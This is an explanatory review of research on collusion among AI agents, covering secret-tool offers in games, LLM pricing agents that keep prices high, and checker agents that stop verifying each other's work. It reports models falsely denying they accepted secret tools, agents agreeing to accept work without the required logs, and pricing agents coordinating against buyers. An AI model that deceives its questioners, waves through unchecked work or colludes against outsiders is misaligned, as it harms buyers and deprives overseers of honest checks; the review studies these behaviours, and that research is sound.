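In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and claim that they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim. Whoever loses the challenge fires a revolver with one bullet in six chambers, and the game continues until one player is left. In Cleanup, players collect apples from an orchard, but the apples stop growing unless someone cleans a polluted river. A player can also "zap" a neighbour to freeze them for five steps.

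The researchers offered an agent a tool, either a private message channel or a set of strategic hints, to share with a partner of its choice. Both the agent and the partner could refuse without penalty. The standard offer described the tool as a way to fight the other players and as unfair to them.

Ten of the twelve models accepted each tool at least 98% of the time, and the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. The four smallest models accepted all 4,000 offers they received. A model that refuses can also block other models' alliances. For example, when GPT-4.1 accepted the hints, it chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time, so only 3% of its offers led to an alliance.

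The researchers then changed the wording of the offer. The table shows how often three of the models accepted, giving the figure for the channel first, then the one for the hints.

| Wording of the offer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: from the game's designer, unfair, for use against others | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Found in a pool of tools, still called unfair | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 52%, 100% |
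| Found in a pool, for use against others, not called unfair | 0%, 0% | 0%, 86% | 100%, 100% |
| Neutral: private, with no mention of unfairness or of fighting others | 100%, 49% | 58%, 90% | 100%, 100% |
| Lists ethical concerns | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Lists ethical concerns and possible penalties | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Both models that refused the standard offer often accepted the same tools under the neutral wording. They took fair tools, open to all players, at most 37% of the time, so they weren't simply accepting anything described neutrally. An agent could read the neutral offer of a channel as harmless private conversation, though the agent was told that other players didn't know about the tool. The neutral wording is the more realistic test, because someone who wants an agent to collude has no reason to call the tool unfair.

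Newer models were also sensitive to wording. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 accepted the channel every time under the neutral wording. When Zeng and Rudzicz called it unfair, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted it 6% of the time, GPT-5.5 10%, Sonnet 5 never and Opus 5 still every time. Sonnet 5 refused both tools whenever the prompt mentioned an outside evaluator, even one that couldn't see its decision.

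The researchers later asked these newer models whether they had accepted a secret tool. The models falsely denied it in 72 of 456 cases. Nearly all of these denials came when the questioner could see the model's answer but not the record. Under that condition, Sonnet 5 denied it every time and usually denied accepting fair tools as well. Opus 5 never denied accepting a secret tool.

### What the alliances did to the other players

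Zeng and Rudzicz use a definition of collusion from Foxabbott and colleagues, which requires every colluder to earn more and every victim to earn less than in a baseline without collusion. Neither game's results clearly met both conditions. The table gives average scores per player and game before and after a pair began using the secret channel.

| | Colluders before | Colluders after | Others before | Others after |
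|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar | 10.33 | 31.80 | 2.99 | 3.06 |
| Cleanup | 6.79 | 5.87 | 5.54 | 0.32 |

In Liar's Bar, the colluders challenged other players' claims 98% of the time before the alliance and 31% afterwards. Their scores tripled, while the others' scores hardly changed. The researchers argue that the others lost out, citing as evidence that they scored less than the same players did in games without tools. But that gap existed before the alliance began. The others still fell further behind the colluders, which matters because the player with the most points wins.

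In Cleanup, the other two players lost nearly everything and the colluders gained nothing measurable, whereas the cartel earned its members 25. The average total for all four players fell from about 24.7 apples to 12.4. The colluders zapped as often as before, so they probably stopped zapping each other and kept the other two frozen. In some games they stood beside an apple without collecting it, waiting to zap an opponent.

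The players in these games were all small, older models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and each condition had only three runs. The prompts also encouraged the harm, because the hints told the pair never to challenge each other and to eliminate the other players. In Liar's Bar, 74% of private-channel messages contained a promise not to challenge the partner. Zeng and Rudzicz say the agents came up with these promises themselves, but the invitation to join a hint alliance already listed such a promise as a commitment, and the channel's invitation followed the same template. The adoption figures are therefore stronger evidence than the game scores.

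### What the models said about the harm

The researchers collected 40 explanations from GPT-4.1 for accepting the standard offer and 40 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 for refusing it. GPT-4.1 acknowledged the unfairness in 36 and mentioned winning or survival in all 40. In 10, it argued that others might get the same tool later. Claude mentioned an unfair advantage in 35 and appealed to fairness or the integrity of the game in all 40. In 11, it said it would rather lose.

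The offer used the word "unfair", so a model could repeat the word without having thought about the other players. In a second test, the researchers offered the channel ten times in one conversation, with a stronger ethical argument each time, including a claim that other players' scores fall by more than 80%. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 40%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 accepted every time.

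Zeng and Rudzicz treat refusal as the right answer. But an agent might reasonably accept an extra move offered by the designer of a bluffing game, and no person lost anything. The result is more worrying if the same models would accept a private channel with a competitor's pricing agent, which the experiment didn't test.

### Whether the fault lies in the skill or the goals

Dafoe and colleagues give several reasons to think that cooperative skill brings such harms. An agent that understands another's needs also understands its weaknesses, and an agent that can make a credible promise can also make a credible threat. Cooperation often depends on punishment, as when a contract penalizes a side that breaks it. Competition between groups may also be one of the best ways to train cooperation, and agents trained that way would learn to work together against outsiders.

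One proposal is to favour skills that help cooperation more than coercion. For example, contracts that bind several parties might be safer than commitments one agent makes alone. Such contracts could protect the parties from each other, but a contract between agents A and B is also what shuts out a third agent, C.

The other view is that the skill is neutral and the fault lies in the agents' goals. Suppose the cartel's agents maximise their profit plus w times the consumer surplus. If they sell Q units, this sum equals (10 − Q)Q + wQ²/2, which is highest when Q = 10/(2 − w). If w is 0, they act as an ordinary cartel and sell 5 units at a price of 7. If w is 1, they sell 10 units at a price of 2, which is the competitive result, although they still coordinate perfectly. If w is 1/2, the price is 5.33, and profit and consumer surplus are both 22.2. Profit is then 2.8 lower than in the ordinary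 cartel, and consumer surplus is 9.7 higher.

Developers could try to do something similar with instructions to a language model. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs a model to list everyone involved, look for solutions that benefit them all, and consider what each person would consent to. Buyers probably wouldn't consent to a price of 7. The method depends on the model identifying the outsiders and inferring their wishes correctly, since the outsiders aren't there to correct it.

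The secret-tools experiment gives the second view some support. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the unfair hints fell from 100% to 14%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell to 24%. But GPT-4.1 still always accepted the channel, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and all eight open-weight models in the test answered as before. Leaving out a competitive goal is evidently not enough to make most models consider the other players' interests.

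A seller's agent that ignores buyers may be doing just what its principal wants. In the calculation, giving buyers any weight above zero costs the sellers money, so sellers have little reason to do so unless the law or the model's developer requires it.

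## Tacit collusion between pricing agents

Most recent tests of whether pricing programs can learn to collude without communicating use versions of one simulated market.

### The standard experiment

Two sellers set their prices at the same time, period after period. Each unit costs 1 to make. Buyers see the two products as similar but not identical, so a seller that undercuts its rival wins only some of the rival's customers. If A charges p_A and B charges p_B, A's share of the possible buyers is

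exp((2 − p_A)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p_A)/0.25) + exp((2 − p_B)/0.25) + 1]

Here exp is the exponential function, and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. The sellers don't know this formula and have to learn from past prices, sales and profits.

Researchers compare the outcome with two benchmarks. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single period. It is 1.47, and each seller then earns 0.22 per possible buyer. The monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is about 1.92, and each then earns 0.34. A collusion index places the actual profit between these two:

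index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An average profit of 0.28 gives an index of 0.5. The index can be low even when buyers are doing badly. If both sellers charge 2.50, so many buyers leave that each seller earns only 0.16 and the index is negative.

### Q-learners and the forced price cut

The economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published the best-known version in 2020. Their sellers were Q-learners, a simple kind of reinforcement learner. A Q-learner keeps a table with an entry for each combination of last period's prices and the price it could charge now. The entry estimates the profit that will follow, with later profit counting for less. After each period, the learner updates the entry it has just used:

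new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next period)

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026; first version 2025) sets α to 0.15 and δ to 0.95 for its Q-learners. With these values, an old estimate of 5, a profit of 0.3 and a best next estimate of 5.2 give a new estimate of 5.04. The learner usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes explores by picking a price at random, which it does less often over time.

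Pairs of Q-learners ended up charging more than the competitive price. To find out why, Calvano and colleagues waited until the learners had settled and then forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both returned to the high price over the next few periods. Lee (2026) notes in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that economists regard this pattern of punishment and return as the characteristic sign of tacit collusion. A Q-learner can produce it because its table has separate entries for periods that follow a price cut. The table contains nothing about what the rival believes or wants, so the experiment showed that the learners respond to each other, but not that they model each other.

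Q-learners of this kind are also very slow. Keppo and colleagues, following Calvano's method, counted a learner as finished only when its preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row. For a shop that set its prices once a day, that would take 274 years.

### Collusion or unfinished learning?

Some economists think high prices can appear because the learners stop exploring too soon. Lee credits this finding to Abada and Lambin and to den Boer and colleagues. Suppose seller A tries a price of 1.70 early on, while seller B is trying 1.50. A earns only 0.20 and marks 1.70 as a poor choice. Later both settle at 1.80 and earn 0.33 each. A could now earn 0.36 by charging 1.70, but it has almost stopped exploring and may never try that price again. In Keppo and colleagues' version, the chance of trying a random price falls to 2% after 1,000 periods.

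If this explanation is right, a learner that can work out what its other prices would have earned should compete harder. Lee cites work by Asker and colleagues in which this ability determined whether prices ended up competitive. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference in a harsher market, where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every buyer. Pairs of learners that could calculate the profit from every possible price reached the competitive region within 10,000 periods, while pairs that learned only from the profits they made took a median of about 600,000.

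In those tests, one pair of sellers stayed close to the highest allowed price. Both used UCB, a rule that favours options it has tried less often. UCB doesn't use the rival's prices or plan ahead, so punishment is unlikely to explain the high price.

The response to the forced price cut counts against the simplest version of the critics' argument, because a seller that answers a cut with a cut has learned more than a habit of charging a high price. It doesn't prove that the threat of punishment keeps the price high. Buyers pay the same whether the high price comes from unfinished learning or from the threat of punishment, but more exploration should lower it in the first case and might not in the second.

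### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024). Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. A single adopter should also have gained if the software only found better prices for its user, so the result suggests that the software weakened competition between the stations.

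The researchers had no list of which stations used the software, so they inferred which ones did from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. Pump prices also can't show whether the programs had learned to punish, had stopped learning too early, or were following a rule the vendor had written.

Lee mentions two related studies of real markets. Musolff found repricing patterns on Amazon that fit tacit collusion. Brown and MacKay found that when some sellers adopt faster pricing technology than others, every seller's prices rise. A slow seller has little reason to cut its price if a faster rival will match the cut almost at once.

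### High prices without threats

A seller can also raise prices by exploiting the way its rival learns. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a rival that uses a "no-regret" learning algorithm, which in the long run earns at least as much as the best single price would have earned against the same competing prices. Many standard algorithms have this guarantee. When the other seller looks for a profitable way to price against the learner, prices end up well above the competitive level, even if that seller draws its prices from a fixed random distribution without responding to what the learner does.

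Suppose two sellers have no costs and can charge any whole number from 1 to 10. One buyer arrives each round, pays up to 10, and buys from the cheaper seller, choosing at random if the prices are equal. Ordinary competition would push both prices down to 1 or 2, and neither seller would earn more than 1 per round on average. Now suppose one seller, the optimiser, tosses a coin each round to decide whether to charge 4 or 10. The other seller, the learner, discovers the following:

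| Learner's price | When it sells | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Always | 3 |
| 4 | When the optimiser charges 10, and half the time when it charges 4 | 3 |
| 9 | When the optimiser charges 10 | 4.5 |
| 10 | Half the time when the optimiser charges 10 | 2.5 |

No other price does better than 9, so the learner settles there. The optimiser sells at 4 in half the rounds and earns 2 on average. The buyer pays 6.5 on average.

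The optimiser's price never depends on the learner's, so it makes no threats. Whenever it charges 10, it loses a sale that it could have won at 8. But if it took those sales, the learner would make no sales at 9 and would learn to charge less. The optimiser gives up those sales to influence what the learner learns, which makes this a case of opponent shaping. Unlike a victim of extortion, the learner gains from being manipulated, and the buyer bears the whole cost.

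Some algorithms can be relied on to compete, unlike two sellers of the optimiser's kind. Bichler and colleagues cite a proof about sellers with a stronger guarantee, that they could not have earned more by replacing every use of one price with another. If both sellers have this guarantee, neither earns more than a single price step, which is 1 in the example. The optimiser lacks it because, with the learner at 9, it would have earned more by replacing every 10 with an 8.

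### Language models and price wars

Language models can set prices without first being trained on the market, so they are much easier to deploy than Q-learners. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer first reported in 2024 that language models also reach high prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes their experiment in detail. Two copies of GPT-4 set prices in Calvano's market for 300 periods. Each saw the last 100 periods, including its rival's prices, and kept written plans and insights between periods. The two copies couldn't message each other.

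Fish and colleagues tested two prompts, 21 times each. Both told the agent to maximise its long-run profit. The first also warned against anything that would undermine profitability. The second encouraged exploration, including aggressive pricing, and mentioned that undercutting a competitor can increase sales. Prices ended above the competitive level under both prompts, but they were higher under the first, in some cases above the monopoly price.

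The agents often wrote about avoiding price wars, especially under the first prompt. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, the researchers rewound finished runs to an earlier point, replaced an agent's notes with text expressing worry about a price war, and reran the market from there. The agent then charged significantly more.

This is the best evidence in these studies that a language model's reasoning about its rival can raise its prices, because the researchers changed the reasoning and kept the market the same. However, the researchers wrote the planted notes themselves, and an agent may treat its notes as instructions. The agents also raised or lowered their prices after a rival did the same. That fits rewarding and punishing the rival, but a seller that only copied its rival's last price would behave the same way.

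Garra repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, and found a weaker effect. Under the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but about 5% ended above the monopoly price. Under the second, 29% ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below it.

### When the sellers differ in patience, data or design

Real competitors rarely run identical agents. Keppo and colleagues started from two results in the theory of repeated games. One is that the less patient seller limits what the pair can sustain, because both have to prefer the long-run gain from high prices. The other concerns what a seller can see. If a seller notices a rival's price cut only with probability ρ, the patience the rival needs is

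(D − C) / [(D − C) + ρ(C − N)]

where D is the profit from undercutting, C the profit from holding the high price, and N the competitive profit. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the earlier threshold of 0.5 rises to 0.67 if the seller notices only half of the cuts, and to 0.91 if it notices one in ten.

The researchers then ran a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in the standard market. They set each agent's patience in its prompt, with a discount factor of 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for impatient ones. They ran each pairing ten times for up to 1,000 periods, ending a run early once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods.

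| Pair of sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price by |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, but one can't see the other's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Patient model and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| Patient model and a Q-learner that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
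| Larger and smaller model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that pairing a language model with a Q-learner disrupts collusion entirely, because these pairs never settled. But the price against the Q-learner that was still learning was as high as in the pair with unequal data, which they describe as medium collusion. They also report the lower of the two sellers' final prices for the pairs that never settled, which makes those prices look more competitive than the others in the table.

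The study was designed to measure prices, not to establish how the agents reached them. In their written reasons, the agents often mentioned avoiding price wars. In the runs with unequal data, the better-informed seller raised its price to 1.65 early on. The researchers interpret this as an attempt to coordinate, but the agent said at the time that it wanted to test demand at a higher price. Its rival couldn't see the increase in any case, and kept its price at 1.60. The informed seller later settled at 1.55 and took some of the rival's customers.

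### Who raises the price and who profits

Lee mixed models from four companies in a market with four sellers, where the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, each the cheapest its company offered and each with its reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Each model saw the last 20 periods and kept short notes. Lee ran every combination 20 times, for 200 periods each time, and measured the last 50 periods. Lee counted a run as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50.

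| Four sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| All Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| All DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| All GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

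The GPT sellers have a negative index because their prices drifted far above the monopoly level. These prices hurt buyers more than a cartel would have and earned the sellers little.

Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude always at 2.50. Both lowered their prices during the first 30 periods and then almost stopped changing them. Prices in a market with Gemini started higher and tended to settle higher, so Gemini could raise a market's price without planning to. The evidence for this is the overall pattern, because no single mixture had a statistically significant effect on Lee's main test after a correction for testing seven mixtures.

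The division of the profits is clearer. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That six-cent gap was enough to give DeepSeek an index of 0.87 and Gemini 0.59. The seller that holds the price up loses customers to sellers that charge slightly less, which economists call price leadership. Across all the pairings, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. The order of the top two isn't fixed, since Claude came out slightly ahead of DeepSeek in the markets with one of each model.

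The high prices seem to owe more to agents that stopped experimenting than to agents that deterred each other, which is close to what the critics said about Q-learners. If punishment were keeping prices high, sellers should have cut their own prices when a rival undercut them. But after period 30, Gemini cut its price in the period after a new undercut only 22% of the time, and Claude only 18%. With such weak responses, undercutting could be profitable. Lee calculates that a seller that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the other three held theirs would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Yet after period 30, Gemini changed its price in only 8% of periods and Claude in only 3%.

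Gemini and Claude mentioned cooperation or coordination in about half of their notes. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price stayed at 3.00 and the agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes, even though each seller earned less than half of the competitive profit. The notes are therefore not a reliable sign that the agents understood the market. Lee treats them as descriptions, not as evidence of what caused the prices.

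### What the agent sees of its rival

Bichler and colleagues used the same model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, and varied the information it received and how it answered. Most of their tests used the market with identical products, where the cost is 0.10 and buyers pay up to 0.36.

One version of the agent resembled Fish and colleagues' design. It saw a full record of the last 100 periods, including the rival's prices, and set a price in every period. When two of these agents competed, prices stayed high and buyers kept 15% of the total gains from trade. The other version saw a summary of its own sales and profits at each price, but not the rival's prices. Every 25 or 50 periods it wrote down how often to use each price, and a program drew prices at random in those proportions. When two of these agents competed, prices fell close to cost and buyers kept 95% of the gains.

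To find out which change mattered, the researchers altered one feature of the standard market at a time. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the agents were asked for a list of probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's prices cut the price rise roughly in half, and so did replacing the full record with a summary.

The agents' notes changed in the same way. When agents had a full record and could see rival prices, 96% to 99% of the notes discussed the rival, for instance how to avoid a price war. When they had a summary and couldn't see rival prices, 3% to 6% did. In the high-price runs, agents sometimes rejected a profitable undercut because they expected the rival to lower its prices later, which is at least a stated prediction of how another agent would react. But an agent that can't see its rival's prices has little to write about the rival, and the researchers treat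 the notes as a record of behaviour, not a direct view of the model's reasoning. Unlike Fish and colleagues, they didn't plant or remove notes.

The researchers also paired agents that used the two different interfaces. In one run, an agent with the full record charged the maximum of 0.36 in each of the last 100 periods. Its rival saw a summary of its own results and the first agent's prices, and chose a new set of probabilities every period. The rival matched the price of 0.36 in two thirds of those periods and undercut it by one step, 0.013, in the rest. It earned 130 per period when it matched and about 247 when it undercut, because undercutting won every buyer. The rival took 66% of the profit, and the first agent did not lower its price in response.

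When the researchers hid the full-record agent's prices from that rival, the rival inferred from its own sales that high prices were still profitable. Prices moved in cycles and averaged 0.26, and the rival earned 71% of the profit. Hiding prices therefore lowered them, but not to the competitive level. These were single runs, and other pairings reversed which agent earned more.

In another single run, a full-record agent came close to manipulating a learner without threats. It faced a simple program that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after a period without sales. From the third period on, the agent charged the same price as the program, so the two split the buyers. The program counted this as a sale and raised its price again. By period 21 both were charging the maximum. Matching the program's price led the program to raise it, but the run doesn't show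 that the agent matched the price for that reason.

A better-informed learner was much harder for the language model to lead. One algorithm that could calculate the profit from every price set its own price a step or two below the language model's high price. The language model gave up its high price after about 200 of the 300 periods, and the algorithm earned 71% of the profit over all 300.

### A private channel and a public board

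All of these agents had to coordinate through prices alone. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents could also talk. Between three and eight agents with the same wholesale cost of 10 competed on price, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, one agent wrote to the others in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

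This agent was colluding explicitly, since it openly signalled to its rivals with an argument that appealed to their interests as well as its own. Anthropic also removed all direct communication, and the agents then used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. The company calls this collusion too, but gives no price level or competitive benchmark. Matching alone isn't evidence of a high price, because sellers of the same product would also match to the penny if they had competed the price down to cost.

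### Why the conclusions differ

Keppo and colleagues call collusion fragile when agents differ, while Lee finds that mixing models makes no significant difference on average, but the two studies mixed different kinds of sellers. In both, prices failed to settle when one kind of seller kept changing its price, as the Q-learners and GPT-5 nano did. Mixtures in which every seller stopped adjusting its price, such as Claude with Gemini or larger with smaller DeepSeek models, settled at a high price. Lee also cites Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who paired models from three companies in a market where sellers choose quantities and found that mixed pairs colluded about as much as identical ones.

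Impatience also had different effects on different models. When Keppo and colleagues repeated some tests with GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers charged 2.31 on average, far above the monopoly price of 1.92, while a patient and an impatient seller charged 2.00. The researchers count the mixed pair's lower price as weaker collusion. But if both sellers in each pair charged the average price, the standard demand formula gives each seller a profit of 0.24 at 2.31 and 0.33 at 2.00, which puts the mixed pair much closer to the monopoly profit. Buyers paid less with the mixed pair, but still more than a monopolist would have charged.

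Keppo and colleagues' figures overstate how much the number of sellers matters. They report that patient DeepSeek sellers charged 36% above the competitive price with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, and they conclude that five sellers fail to collude. All these figures use 1.47 as the competitive price, which is correct only for two sellers. Under the demand formula, each added seller lowers the competitive price and raises the monopoly price.

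| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price charged | Distance from competitive to monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 73% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 26% |

Prices fell as the market grew from three sellers to five, as oligopoly theory predicts. Three sellers reached the monopoly price exactly, and with five, even the lowest final price was about 15% above the competitive price. But Lee's four Claude sellers came closer to the monopoly profit than four DeepSeek sellers would have at a price of 1.63, so the choice of model can matter more than the number of competitors.

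Prompts account for some of the remaining differences. Lee's prompt is a shortened form of the one that gave Fish and colleagues their highest prices, and Bichler and colleagues' full-record agent used an adapted version of it. The studies may therefore overstate how high prices would go under other instructions. But the wording doesn't determine the outcome by itself. Bichler and colleagues gave the same profit-oriented prompt to the agent that updated every 50 periods from a summary, and its prices fell close to cost.

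## Agents that collude against the people they work for

When pricing agents keep prices high, their principals gain at the buyers' expense. Agents can also make agreements that harm their own principals. Suppose a company can't inspect everything one agent does, so it has a second agent check the first. If the two agree that the checker will approve whatever it receives, the company will rely on unchecked work.

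### A side deal with the checker

Economists analysed this problem in human organisations before AI agents existed. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper that became a journal article in 1986, describes an organisation with three levels: a principal, a supervisor and an agent who does the work. In one example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports to the principal. The principal can't judge the quality directly, so the engineer can hide faults.

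If the principal can see every payment between the worker and the engineer, it can easily get an honest report. It pays the engineer a fixed wage, so he gains nothing by lying, and pays the worker less when the engineer reports faults.

Secret payments spoil this arrangement. Suppose the worker earns 100 if the engineer reports no faults and 60 if he reports some. When the engineer finds faults, a false report earns the worker an extra 40. The engineer's wage is the same either way, so any secret payment between 0 and 40 leaves both better off. If the principal gives the engineer a bonus of 25 for reporting faults, he will want more than 25 to keep quiet. The worker can pay up to 40, so any payment between 25 and 40 still leaves both better off.

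The side deal is profitable whenever the worker's gain from a false report exceeds the engineer's bonus for a true one. To prevent it, the principal has to raise the bonus to 40, the full amount it saves by cutting the worker's pay. The bonus also makes the engineer's income uncertain. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) describes the best contract in Tirole's model as a compromise between deterring side deals and insuring a supervisor who dislikes risk.

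Tirole finds that if the principal sees only that the pieces have arrived, hidden payments make the supervisor useless and the principal does better not to hire one. He calls this an extreme case. A principal that later learns something about quality, for instance from customers' complaints, can tie the engineer's pay to what it learns.

Hidden payments in real organisations are usually favours, which may be worth less to the person who receives them than they cost the giver. If a favour that costs the worker 40 is worth only 20 to the engineer, a bonus of 20 is enough to prevent the deal. Courts won't enforce a promised favour, so the worker and the engineer have to trust each other. Tirole argues that long relationships help coalitions like this survive, which may be why organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants from post to post. As evidence that such coalitions exist,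 he cites the sociologist Crozier, who found that foremen in two French public bodies usually sided with the employees they supervised.

Tirole's engineer inspects the pieces and then lies about them. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds the case in which the worker pays the supervisor to stop inspecting. Recent experiments with language models produced something similar, although neither agent paid the other.

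### Two agents that stop checking each other

Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang ran the best-known of these experiments in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). Two agents using the same model work through ten episodes. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, each agent first completes its own task, such as testing Python code, querying a database or extracting data. The two then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work.

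Under the rule, an agent must reject unless it has received the other agent's complete log, which records every step that agent took. But the agents can send each other only about 1,000 characters per episode, and the average log has 5,289, so the complete log never arrives and they must always reject.

The reward favours acceptance. Both agents get 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reprints the prompt, which tells them to maximise their total reward "while complying with the current verdict policy". After each episode, they learn their reward and whether each verdict was right, and each writes a private note that stays in its memory.

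In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) calculate how strong the temptation is to accept without evidence. In their experiment with Qwen3.6-27B, the agents got 87% of their tasks right, so accepting without evidence earns an average of 8.7 points and rejecting earns 1.3. The table adds up the two verdicts to give each agent's average reward.

| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 17.4 | 10.0 |
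| **A rejects** | 10.0 | 2.6 |

Accepting raises an agent's own reward by 7.4 points whatever the other agent does, unlike cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. It also raises the other agent's reward by the same amount, so neither has to trust or threaten the other.

Luo and colleagues report that both agents accepted without the log at least once in 93.6% of runs across the ten models, although nobody suggested that they break the rule or offered them a secret tool, as Zeng and Rudzicz did with theirs. According to Rzeczpospolita, accepting without the log became the norm in 79% of runs, and 66% of all episodes ended with both agents accepting.

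The models differed widely. Luo and colleagues recalculated the results from the published records for ten of the 50 task sequences and found that both agents accepted in 14% of episodes with Gemma 4 31B, 82% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 85% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Accuracy can't explain the gap between Gemma and Gemini, which solved 86% and 83.5% of their tasks, although a more accurate model does have more to gain by accepting, because its partner's work is more often right.

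### Three routes to mutual acceptance

Rzeczpospolita describes three ways in which pairs reached this point, and they make very different demands on an agent's theory of mind.

Gemini 3.7 Flash agents negotiated openly in 90% of runs. They agreed in their messages that, since the log wouldn't fit, both should accept and collect the points. An agent that proposes this needs enough of an idea of its partner's goals to expect that the partner wants the points too. If the partner is reluctant, the agent also has to work out what the partner believes about the rule and which argument might change that belief. It doesn't have to worry that the partner will break its promise, because the partner gets points by keeping it.

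In 62.5% of runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent took the risk of accepting and earned points, and the other then lowered its own standards. The second agent can work out what its partner did from the feedback. If it knows that its own answer was right, and the feedback shows that its partner judged the answer correctly, the partner must have accepted. The second agent needs to notice that accepting earned points, but it doesn't need to know why its partner accepted, so a simple reinforcement learner could do the same.

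In 68% of runs, both Claude Opus 4.6 agents decided, without discussing it, that they could ignore the rule. To reach this decision, each agent only has to learn that its partner's work is usually correct, which the feedback shows every time the agent rejects good work. It doesn't need any insight into how its partner thinks.

The agents persuaded themselves in their private notes to accept without the raw log. After being told that several of its rejections were wrong, one Qwen agent wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and then accepted. In the records that Luo and colleagues examined, all 100 Claude Opus 4.6 agents and 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. Claude agents that were still rejecting accepted in the next episode after 97.2% of such notes and after none of their other notes.

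### Whether the habit outlasts its cause

Cahyono tested what keeps the agents accepting once they have started. He let pairs play a shorter version of the game, with only code-checking tasks, until both agents had accepted in two episodes. He saved each pair's history and restarted the game from it under different conditions, to compare the same pair with and without each change. The study used 15 pairs from each of three models.

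The table shows how often both agents accepted in the next few episodes. In the rows about memory, the reward had also stopped without announcement.

| What Cahyono changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Stopped the reward without telling the agents | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Stopped the reward and told them | 56% | 100% | 97% |
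| Took away 10 points for each unverified acceptance, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Deleted their private notes | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Deleted the reasons they gave for verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Deleted their past messages to each other | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Wiped their whole memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never received a reward never both accepted, so the reward starts the habit, but the habit can continue without it. The second row is weak evidence that it can continue, because although the agents no longer saw any rewards or feedback, their prompt still told them to maximise their total reward and nobody told them that it had stopped. The third row is stronger evidence, because an announcement told the agents that the reward had ended. After reading it, a DeepSeek agent still regarded accepting as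 what the protocol required, and wrote, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept."

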